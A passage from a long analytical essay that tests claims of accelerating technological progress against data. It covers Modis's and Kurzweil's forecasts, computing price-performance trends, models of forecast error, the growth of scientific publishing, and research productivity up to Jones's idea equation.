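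*The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) also argues that far too many events would have to be missing from the lists to cancel the acceleration. This is convincing for the history of life as a whole, because at the modern rate of about one milestone every fifty years, there would have been 80 million since life began. The argument is much weaker for the past 5,000 years, the period that fixes the final date. The same rate gives 100 milestones for that period, where Modis has eight, and a historian could name 100 without much trouble.

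The second defence is to test whether the final date stays the same when the compiler becomes stricter or more lenient about what counts as a major event. If the acceleration is real, only the ratio between gaps should change. Modis's longer list and Panov's shorter one roughly fit this pattern. But the test can't distinguish a real acceleration from fading memory. If we remember fewer events the further back we look, the remembered events also converge on about the same date, the present, however many of them we keep.

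Fossil lineages are more useful here because their final dates need not fall near the present. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* describes work by Chaline and colleagues on the major evolutionary events in three groups of mammals. Each interval between events was shorter than the last by a factor of about 1.7. The final date was close to the present for North American horses, which died out ten thousand years ago, about two million years ahead for primates, and ten to sixty million years ahead for rodents. Fading memory alone wouldn't obviously produce three different dates. However, the same review warns that the results are statistically significant only if the researchers fixed the dates of the major events independently of the mathematical analysis. This warning also applies to the lists of human milestones.

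### Modis's forecasts since 2002

Since the formula links complexity to gaps, each of Modis's fitted curves also gives dates for the milestones to come.

| Published | Milestones used | Bell-shaped curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 28, from the Big Bang | 2038, 2083, 2152 | 2013, 2020, 2023 |
| 2020 | the same 28 | about 2033 | 2008, 2015, 2018 |
| 2022 | the same 28 | 2033, 2078, 2146 | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
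| 2025 | 14, from the use of fire | 2050–2052, 2085–2092, 2142–2163 | none given |
| 2026 | the same 14 | about 2050 | none given |

The date changed from 2038 to 2033 because of a different starting year, not new evidence. The first paper counts 38 years from 2000, and the later ones count them from 1995, the date of the Internet milestone. The exponential dates moved by about five years for the same reason.

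For two decades Modis argued against Kurzweil using the dates at which an exponential trend predicted new milestones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the trend required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. By his 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, three of the predicted dates had passed and he had seen no milestone. He took this to confirm the bell-shaped curve and suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The 2022 paper repeats the argument, citing 25 years without anything comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

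Korotayev's hyperbola is no better at predicting milestones. If the gaps between them had kept shrinking at the fitted rate after 1995, new milestones would have followed in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

The 2025 paper starts over and covers only human history. Three of its lists come from Sagan, from Boyer, and from Modis and a colleague. ChatGPT supplied a fourth list of 25 milestones, which Modis checked and edited, and a few scientists suggested one or two additions each. Modis derives 14 milestones from 128 entries. Some familiar milestones have new dates. The old list put the appearance of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago, before the domestication of fire, while the new one puts it at 300,000 years ago, long after fire was domesticated. The fourteenth milestone is AI, which Modis dates to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast.

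Modis's change to the date is an ordinary correction rather than an attempt to rescue his prediction, because he had named AI as a candidate milestone beforehand and openly reports that he missed by ten years. The bell-shaped curve had predicted a gap of 38 years after the Internet, and the exponential curve had predicted 13. He now counts 28 years, so the bell-shaped curve was closer.

His treatment of the peak, however, does look like a rescue of the bell-shaped curve. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives the dates of all 14 milestones, and the gaps from the Renaissance onwards are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Before AI was added, the two equal gaps at the end were the best evidence that acceleration had stopped. AI made the last gap the shortest of all, so by Modis's own measure the pace rose after its supposed peak. Instead of counting this against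 the curve, he refitted it, which moved the peak from 1990, just before the Internet, to roughly 2016, about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. Both peaks fall near the end of the list, and the 2025 paper doesn't fit an exponential for comparison.

Modis reports an R² of 0.985 for the new fit to all milestones, which can't settle the matter. He told Kurzweil in 2012 that a high correlation doesn't show that a curve describes the data well. He now also reports the slope and intercept, which answers the particular objection he made then. But nearly all the values before the Renaissance are close to zero, and he acknowledges that they hardly influence the forecast, so in effect a handful of recent gaps determine where the peak falls.

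The size of those gaps depends on what Modis accepts as a milestone. He had doubted that anyone would remember Facebook, but the fourteenth milestone in the 2026 table is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which includes it. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, so if Modis had given social media its own entry, the exponential's forecast of 2008 would have looked like a success, and the bell-shaped curve would have been wrong by more than 25 years.

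The two curves now give different dates for the next milestone. It should come in about 2036 if the gaps shrink again at the rate of the early milestones, but in 2050 to 2052 according to the refitted bell-shaped curve. Modis has suggested that the next milestone could combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, but he hasn't said how large an advance in these fields would have to be to count as one.

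## The law of accelerating returns and the record of technology performance

Prices and speeds are easier to check than milestones. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart illustrated a broader claim he calls the law of accelerating returns. For computing, he turned the law into a formula that gives a figure for every year.

### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that evolution, whether of species or of machines, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so better computers make improvement faster. As computers deliver more for the money, people also spend more on them, which speeds up improvement further. Together, these effects should make growth faster than exponential.

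Kurzweil accepts that every method of improving a technology, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches a limit. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to follow an S-curve and stop by 2019. He argues that a new paradigm takes over as the old one nears its limit. By his count, computing had already gone through five paradigms, ending with the integrated circuit, and he expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

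Kurzweil's argument doesn't guarantee that a new technology will be ready when an old one reaches its limits. Passenger aircraft went from propellers to jets to supersonic jets, but nothing faster replaced the supersonic airliner. The leading AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits, so computing hasn't yet made the paradigm change Kurzweil expected.

Kurzweil also estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000 years, and further acceleration could account for the difference. Neither figure can be checked, because there is no unit for measuring progress.

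### From the argument to a formula

The model for computing has three quantities: V, the computing power that a dollar buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, total spending on computing.

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂NV

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge, and the second makes knowledge grow with the total amount of computing that people buy. Together they give V a growth rate of C₁C₂N. If spending is constant, growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and V follows a double exponential, which has no singularity. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip, because its exponent rises only with the square of time, but the equations do lead to the double exponential that Kurzweil describes.)

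Kurzweil calls the first equation, which makes computing power V proportional to knowledge W, conservative because a better circuit and a better processor design multiply each other's benefits. This proportionality also rules out a singularity. If V rose as any power of W above one, knowledge would grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity in a finite time, even with constant spending.

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and matched them with this double exponential:

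calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |

Ray Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing late in 2023.

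### Computing prices since 2001

The best recent check is *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. It divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. AI chips are a fair comparison because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations.

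By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second (the number of calculations times the number of bits in each), or about 1.75 × 10^14 calculations per second with 8-bit numbers. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second, over 600 times as many. Allowing for inflation since 2000 roughly halves the gap, but computing is still about eight years behind the formula.

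The gap is also widening. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, while the formula predicts that it should more than double every year. Three years is a short period, and the gains came in bursts as buyers moved to each new generation of chips, but growth also fell short over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip, released in 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than the company's P100 was at its launch in 2016, while the formula predicts a 770-fold gain over those nine years.

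Earlier studies don't show doubling times getting steadily shorter either. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports that performance per dollar rose tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century, which is a doubling every 1.2 years. In the data up to 2017, the cheapest hardware took 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips (GPUs) in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The latest figure of 1.7 years could mean that growth has sped up again, but these studies measured different hardware. All the recent doubling times are longer than the one year that Kurzweil reported in 2001.

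Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) excludes running costs such as electricity. It also leaves out software improvements, which it notes often bring large speed-ups on the same hardware. Kurzweil's formula, however, is about hardware. If performance per dollar continues to grow at 49% a year, $1,000 will buy the computing power he equates with a human brain between 2036 and 2038.

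A deeper problem is that the explanation behind the formula doesn't fit the growth in spending on computing. In the model, the growth rate of V is proportional to spending. In the fitted formula, that rate rises by only 1.2% a year, so spending should also have risen by 1.2% a year, but it has risen far faster. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, sixteen times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. If AI chips were representative of all computing, the model would imply that price-performance was growing sixteen times as fast by the end of 2025 as in early 2023. Each extra dollar must therefore add much less knowledge than the model assumes.

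### Testing for faster-than-exponential growth

Kurzweil saw that his points bent upwards on a logarithmic scale. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested statistically for such a bend in six series. The series measure data storage, transmission and calculation, each by raw performance and by cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only record-setting entries, so each series shows the best performance known at a given date.

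Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve in which y^λ changes linearly over time, where λ equals −B. Growth is exponential when λ is zero and hyperbolic when λ is negative. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so growth over the whole period was faster than exponential. Each fit also gave a singularity date, but they considered the errors much too large for the dates to be meaningful.

They then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to choose between the models, even though only the hyperbola has a singularity and the joined exponentials grow at a constant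 rate after the break.

Nagy and colleagues disliked the joined exponentials, because a model that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another. They also warned that a model that fits past data well may not predict the future reliably. For computing per dollar, however, joined exponentials with a single change of pace around the Second World War fit the record since 2001 better than continuous acceleration does. The economist William Nordhaus had found the same change of pace in his own series. Even a steady exponential at the pace of the 1990s would have predicted faster improvement than occurred.

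### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

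The two laws suggest different causes of progress. Under Moore's law, progress comes with time, whatever anyone does. *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), which extends Kurzweil's chart to 128 years, describes the trend as exogenous to the economy and the reason for economic growth. Under Wright's law, progress comes from making more of a product, so a government could speed it up by buying more of that product. Progress would also slow if annual production levelled off, because each doubling of cumulative production would then take twice as long as the last.

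*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. The researchers used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data available at a past date and checking its forecasts against what followed. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A third rule, which used only annual production, did worse over short horizons. Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

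Devendra Sahal had proposed an explanation for the near tie decades earlier. If cumulative production grows exponentially, a constant percentage fall in cost per year is also a constant percentage fall per doubling of production, so the two laws are equivalent. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of the 62 cases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that when one law overshoots, the other usually overshoots by a similar amount. The hindcasts therefore can't show whether time or production drives progress. Researchers would need more cases in which production stalled or suddenly surged.

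### Forecasts with error bars

Kurzweil applies his law to all of technology. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014) found similar claims in popular books, including the claim that almost every component of medicine is on an exponential path. Exponential improvement is common, but the rates differ widely. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that costs fell by 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar modules and 2% for milk, while nuclear electricity became more expensive.

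Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far such trends can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost moves by its usual trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. The expected squared error of a forecast is then roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from having measured the trend imperfectly. With five yearly changes, a twenty-year forecast has a typical error about nine times that of a one-year forecast. With thirty-three, it is less than six times as large.

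"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested a formula for forecast errors using 6,391 hindcasts, or forecasts of past data, for 53 technologies over horizons of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, once the model allowed good and bad years to come in runs. Without this adjustment, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones. Technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically, so their forecasts had wider error bars.

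These tests use a constant rate of improvement, so they also test for acceleration. If technologies generally sped up, forecasts based on recent trends would underestimate later progress. Farmer and Lafond instead found that beyond about eleven years, costs fell slightly less than predicted. This is evidence against rapid acceleration in most technologies, but the series are too short to reveal a growth rate that rises by only 1.2% a year, as Kurzweil's does.

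The error bars are probably too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to remove.

Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The model's central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents in 2013 dollars, but the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to over a dollar, and there is a 5% chance that the price won't have fallen at all. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents per watt. After inflation, that is roughly a quarter of the central forecast for 2024, though still within the forecast range.

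More information about a market may not narrow these ranges. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analysed 1.74 million records of electronic components. For 204 performance measures, adding data on products and competing manufacturers did not improve forecasts based on past records alone.

They also looked closely at 29 of these measures and found that progress came in steps. About 78% of substantial advances lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year brought 79% of the total gain on average. Some of this pattern follows from the method, because every period starts with a jump and a record can only stay level or rise. Still, the pattern is a good reason to distrust any claim of acceleration based on two or three years of data.

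### Inventions made from other inventions

Performance curves describe improvement without explaining it. The economist Brian Arthur has proposed that new technologies arise mainly by combining existing ones, so that every invention adds to the stock of parts for the next. A thousand inventions form about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand form about two million. If a fixed share of all pairs produces something new each year, the number of inventions N follows

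dN/dt = μN²

where μ is a constant. This is the hyperbola with B = 1.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, worked out when such a model has a singularity. In their version each invention combines k earlier ones, and inventions become less useful as newer ones appear. If usefulness falls as a power γ of the number of later inventions, then

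dN/dt ∝ N^((1−γ)k)

and there is a singularity when (1 − γ)k is greater than 1. For pairs, γ must be below one half. If inventions combine three at a time, γ can be as high as two-thirds.

The result changes if inventions lose their usefulness exponentially, because only a roughly fixed number of the latest ones can then still be combined with anything. Growth looks hyperbolic at first, while most inventions are still usable, but later settles at a constant number of new inventions per year. Solé and colleagues compare the growing stock of obsolete inventions to a black hole.

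This conclusion depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of later inventions instead of by years. If everything invented in the past thirty years stayed usable, a boom would enlarge the usable stock, and growth could still explode. Choosing between these versions requires knowing whether engineers stop using old ideas because time has passed or because newer ideas have crowded them out.

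Solé and colleagues also fitted the simple model to the later part of the US patent record, which ended in 2010, and got a singularity in 2027. They cautioned that choosing the period is difficult, partly because changes at the patent office affect the count. In earlier periods growth had been exponential or slower. Their fitted curve requires the total number of patents to grow almost fivefold between the end of 2010 and the middle of 2024. The actual total rose by about half, from about 7.9 million to 12 million.

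The simple model also leaves out the people who have to try the combinations. When the number of inventions doubles, the number of pairs quadruples without a matching increase in the number of researchers. Unless research effort keeps pace, researchers will try a smaller and smaller share of the possible combinations.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's reputation rests more on his predictions for specific years than on his formula. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and rated 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In a longer review that year, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and claimed 86% accuracy.

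Independent scores are much lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. Their verdicts were about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought good for a ten-year forecast. For the 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements and rated about a quarter true or weakly true and about two-thirds false or weakly false.

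Much of the disagreement over whether Kurzweil's predictions came true is about wording. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and counted this as correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets or clipped them to their clothes. A stricter judge would require the computer to be part of the garment.

Even a numerical prediction can be disputed. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that by 2010 supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the brain. The fastest machine in 2010 ran at about an eighth of that speed. Kurzweil replied to critics that Google's whole network of computers was in effect a supercomputer and had reached the target.

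Forecasters can score their own predictions strictly. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the 2026 edition scored the previous year's ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

The percentages would be weak evidence about the law of accelerating returns even if everyone agreed on them. Many of the predictions for 2009 followed from one trend, towards small, cheap, connected computers, so they tended to succeed or fail together. Nobody asked other forecasters the same questions in 1999, so there is no comparison to show how many were easy.

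### The forecast for 2029

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has long forecast that machines will match people at every human ability by 2029. He also expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that he still held to 2029, but it gave the increase by 2045 as up to a millionfold. Neither figure can be checked without a unit of intelligence.

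The 2029 date once seemed extreme, but some forecasters now expect greater advances sooner. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Benaich's report predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027, though Lee points out that it doesn't define the term.

Forecasts with stricter definitions can give much later dates. Lee also cites a panel of experts and skilled forecasters who were asked when AI would outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Their median answer was 2050. They answered in April and May 2026, so the figure doesn't reflect any later changes in their views.

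Kurzweil's wording is stricter still, because it covers physical work and allows no exceptions. An AI that outperformed every lawyer and mathematician but couldn't repair a boiler would not meet it. The 2029 forecast is still bold by that standard, though it now looks quite plausible for intellectual work alone.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that won't by itself confirm the law of accelerating returns. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match a brain by 2023, but hardware is about eight years behind his curve. AI companies have made up for this by spending billions of dollars on computing and by improving their software.

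## The growth of science and the falling yield of research

Science has grown for three centuries largely by adding people and money, much as AI companies now keep a trend going by spending more on it. Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, made the best-known measurements of that growth. They don't show whether more science means faster progress or only more papers.

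### Price's growth law

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new physics papers. Between the world wars the running total closely followed an exponential curve, doubling every ten or eleven years. Papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to 1880, and then the field added papers at a roughly constant rate. Price suggested that a field grows exponentially while it is at the research front, where each discovery attracts new workers, and linearly once the front moves on and recruitment stops.

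Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, extended the law to science as a whole. The numbers of papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, an almost millionfold increase. He derived the rate from citations. The average paper receives one citation a year, and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones, so every 12 existing papers lead to one more each year, a growth rate of about 8%. This describes the growth more than it explains it, because the length of a reference list depends on authors' habits and doesn't establish that old papers cause new ones.

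Because science has grown this fast, 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now, a figure Price made famous in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and they live for 45 years after starting work, the share is seven-eighths. The share depends only on the doubling time and how long scientists live after starting work, so it would have been the same in 1800 and is not evidence that the present is unusual.

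Price didn't think the growth could last. Scientists and engineers already made up a couple of percent of the American labour force. He calculated that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026, *Growth of global science*). At his doubling times, a hundredfold increase takes 66 to 100 years, so he put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. Before then, growth had to slow from an exponential to a logistic curve.

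In 1965 Price noted that scientific growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950. He estimated that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, so he expected a "virtual breakdown" in those countries between 1980 and 1995, but he expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

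### Publication counts since Price

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases of publications, the longest of which starts in the seventeenth century. The total grew by 4.1% a year over the whole period, a doubling time of 17.3 years, but the rate varied far more than Price believed. It was about 2.9% until the end of the Napoleonic wars, 5.6% from 1815 to 1881, 3.8% from then until 1952, and 5.1% since, which means a doubling every 14 years, within Price's range. So the literature has grown exponentially since 1952 without accelerating, and more slowly than it did during the Industrial Revolution.

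Bornmann and colleagues found that a single exponential fitted the running total of all publications over the whole record better than a single logistic curve, although the logistic did slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. This test is a poor way to look for a recent slowdown, because the running total keeps rising steeply for years after the yearly number of publications stops growing.

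Yearly counts by country are more revealing. The table uses figures from *Discovery* (2026), a report by NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science.

| | Articles in 2014 | Articles in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.19 million | 3.53 million | +61% |
| China | 379,000 | 1,079,000 | +185% |
| India | 88,000 | 258,000 | +193% |
| United States | 428,000 | 440,000 | +3% |
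| Germany | 106,000 | 109,000 | +3% |
| United Kingdom | 98,000 | 100,000 | +2% |
| Japan | 103,000 | 98,000 | −5% |

World output grew by 4.9% a year, almost exactly the rate since 1952, and China and India supplied about two-thirds of the increase. This closely matches the pattern Price described, with stagnation in the leading countries and growth elsewhere, but his dates were too early. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the British total was still growing by 6.4% a year after 1983. The flat national figures also result partly from the method of counting, which gives each country only its share of an article with foreign co-authors.

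Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, call Price's doomsday forecast "strikingly false" because the world now produces about 3.5 million papers a year. That seems premature, since the literature has grown about twentyfold since 1963, not a hundredfold, and the century in Price's forecast has almost forty years left. Growth in research and development (R&D) spending has already slowed. Price put this spending at a couple of percent of US national income, and NCSES puts it at 3.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024. Baker and colleagues are right that Price underestimated how far universities would spread around the world.

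### What a count of papers measures

Publishing more papers does not necessarily mean producing more knowledge. NCSES warns that the number of fraudulent articles from "paper mills", businesses that sell authorship, is reportedly doubling every year and a half. Even the number of legitimate papers mostly rises and falls with the resources put into research. Tijssen and colleagues find that papers per unit of university research spending have hardly changed since 2003. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, but nearly all of the increase came before 2015.

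Price doubted that ten times as many papers meant ten times as much science. He estimated that the number of authors who write half the papers is about the square root of the total number of authors, so in a country with a million scientists, about a thousand would write half the papers. By that rule, the profession must quadruple for this productive core to double. He also conjectured that a field's stature rises with the logarithm of its size, in which case exponential growth in papers would produce linear progress.

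*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from citation networks. Papers, scientists and journals all grow exponentially in number, but knowledge, as the study measures it, grows linearly. Rapid bursts around key developments give the impression of exponential growth. Knowledge has no agreed unit, as with overall progress in Kurzweil's figures, so the result depends heavily on the choice of measure.

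### Huebner's peak in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, counted innovations instead of papers. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, and defined the rate of innovation as events per year divided by world population. That rate was highest in the 1840s, and a smooth curve through the data peaks in 1873.

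Huebner interpreted the curve as technology approaching an economic limit, beyond which new technologies would cost more than they were worth. He calculated that the world had reached 85% of the limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He also projected that by 2024 the average person would be no more innovative than in the best years of the Dark Ages.

The 1873 peak in Huebner's curve results mostly from dividing by population. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster. Multiplying his fitted curve by population gives about 23 important innovations a year in 1873, 41 around 1980 and 34 in 2004, so the world's total output peaked a century later than output per head. The formula gives about 23 again for 2024. Testing that figure would require extending the list, which ends in 2003, by the same standards.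 Those standards are loose, since the list includes 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions.

As a check, Huebner counted patents granted to US residents, again per head, and found that the rate peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that the rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. It kept rising, and in 2019 the patent office granted US residents about 167,000 patents, or roughly 510 per million people, more than at any point in Huebner's series. Changes in patent law and company strategy explain part of the rise, so it doesn't establish that Americans became more inventive, but the series no longer supports a lasting decline.

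John Smart accepted that Huebner might have found something real but disputed what it meant. In a review that MetaFilter excerpted in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he suggested that human innovation naturally levels off as incomes rise, because people whose needs are met turn towards personal growth. He also argued that machines do a growing share of innovation, where people don't see it. A historian's list could easily miss such improvements. They should show up in performance curves, but those curves give little support for general acceleration.

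Modis took a middle position. According to Nova (2005), in *A dark age of Innovation?*, he agreed that technological change can't speed up forever, but expected a long, slow decline that mirrored the rise. His curve, which isn't divided by population, peaked around 1990, close to the peak in Huebner's total. Much of the century between their main peak dates therefore comes from Huebner dividing his total by population.

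### Research productivity in chips, crops, medicine and firms

Huebner divided by the world's population, which included billions of people who had no chance to do research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses a better denominator, the number of researchers, estimated from R&D spending and the wages of skilled workers. It measures research productivity as the percentage growth that research achieves divided by that number.

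Moore's law is a clear case of the falling yield of research. Chip density kept doubling at the predicted rate from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

| What improved | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Crop yields | about 5% | 14 years |
| New drugs approved | 3.5% | 20 years |
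| Listed US firms, on average | about 10% | 7 years |
| US economy as a whole | 5.1% | 14 years |

Bloom and colleagues compared the yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat with research on those crops. In medicine, they also looked at years of life saved, and found that cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that. For firms, they compared R&D with growth in sales, employment and similar measures, and found that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample.

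Research yields have fallen across the United States economy, not only within fields such as chips and maize. Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by over 40%, so the yield per researcher has fallen about 41-fold. Price's algebra papers suggest that the overall yield could stay steady if new fields opened as old ones slowed, but new fields have not made up for the decline.

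The study's measure counts percentage improvements, which its title doesn't make clear. Ideas became harder to find only in the sense that each doubling of chip density needed more researchers than the last. That is the right sense for a question about growth rates, but it doesn't mean that researchers were achieving less in absolute terms. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of components that each researcher added per chip rose enormously.

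### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that new work had also become less likely to make older work obsolete. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing its references, as though it had replaced them, and low if they cite both. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010.

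Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the data in 2024. If a database has failed to record a paper's references, it cannot count later citations to them, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are much more common in old records. Suppose that the share of papers with missing references falls from 40% to 2%, while the other papers always average 0.02. The overall average then falls by 90%, from 0.41 to 0.04, solely because fewer papers have missing references.

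Holst's group found that most of the decline disappeared when they removed these papers. Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains even in their critics' data. Both claims can be true, because even a small decline is easily statistically significant in a sample of millions of papers. The original percentages are therefore unreliable, but a smaller decline is still plausible.

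Baker and colleagues reject the idea of a crisis in quality, citing continued growth in the number of papers and stable citation patterns. Both are compatible with everything Bloom's group found, because a system can publish more every year while each percentage point of progress takes more research effort. The evidence from chips and crops is also more direct than any citation score, because it measures what the research achieved.

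### Jones's idea equation

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed an equation for this in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if λ is one half, it increases progress by only 41%.

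The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Earlier discoveries can make new ones easier, as the microscope did in biology, or harder, because the easy ones have already been made. The exponent is positive when the first effect is stronger and negative when the second is. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel, and each researcher adds the same absolute amount of knowledge every year.

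Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so L must also rise to keep growth steady. The table shows how many researchers are needed to keep technology improving by 2% a year, assuming that λ is 1 and that 1,000 researchers achieve this rate at the start.

| Year | Level of technology | φ = 1 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
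|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 35 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 70 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,320 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 105 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,520 | 8,000 | 512,000 |

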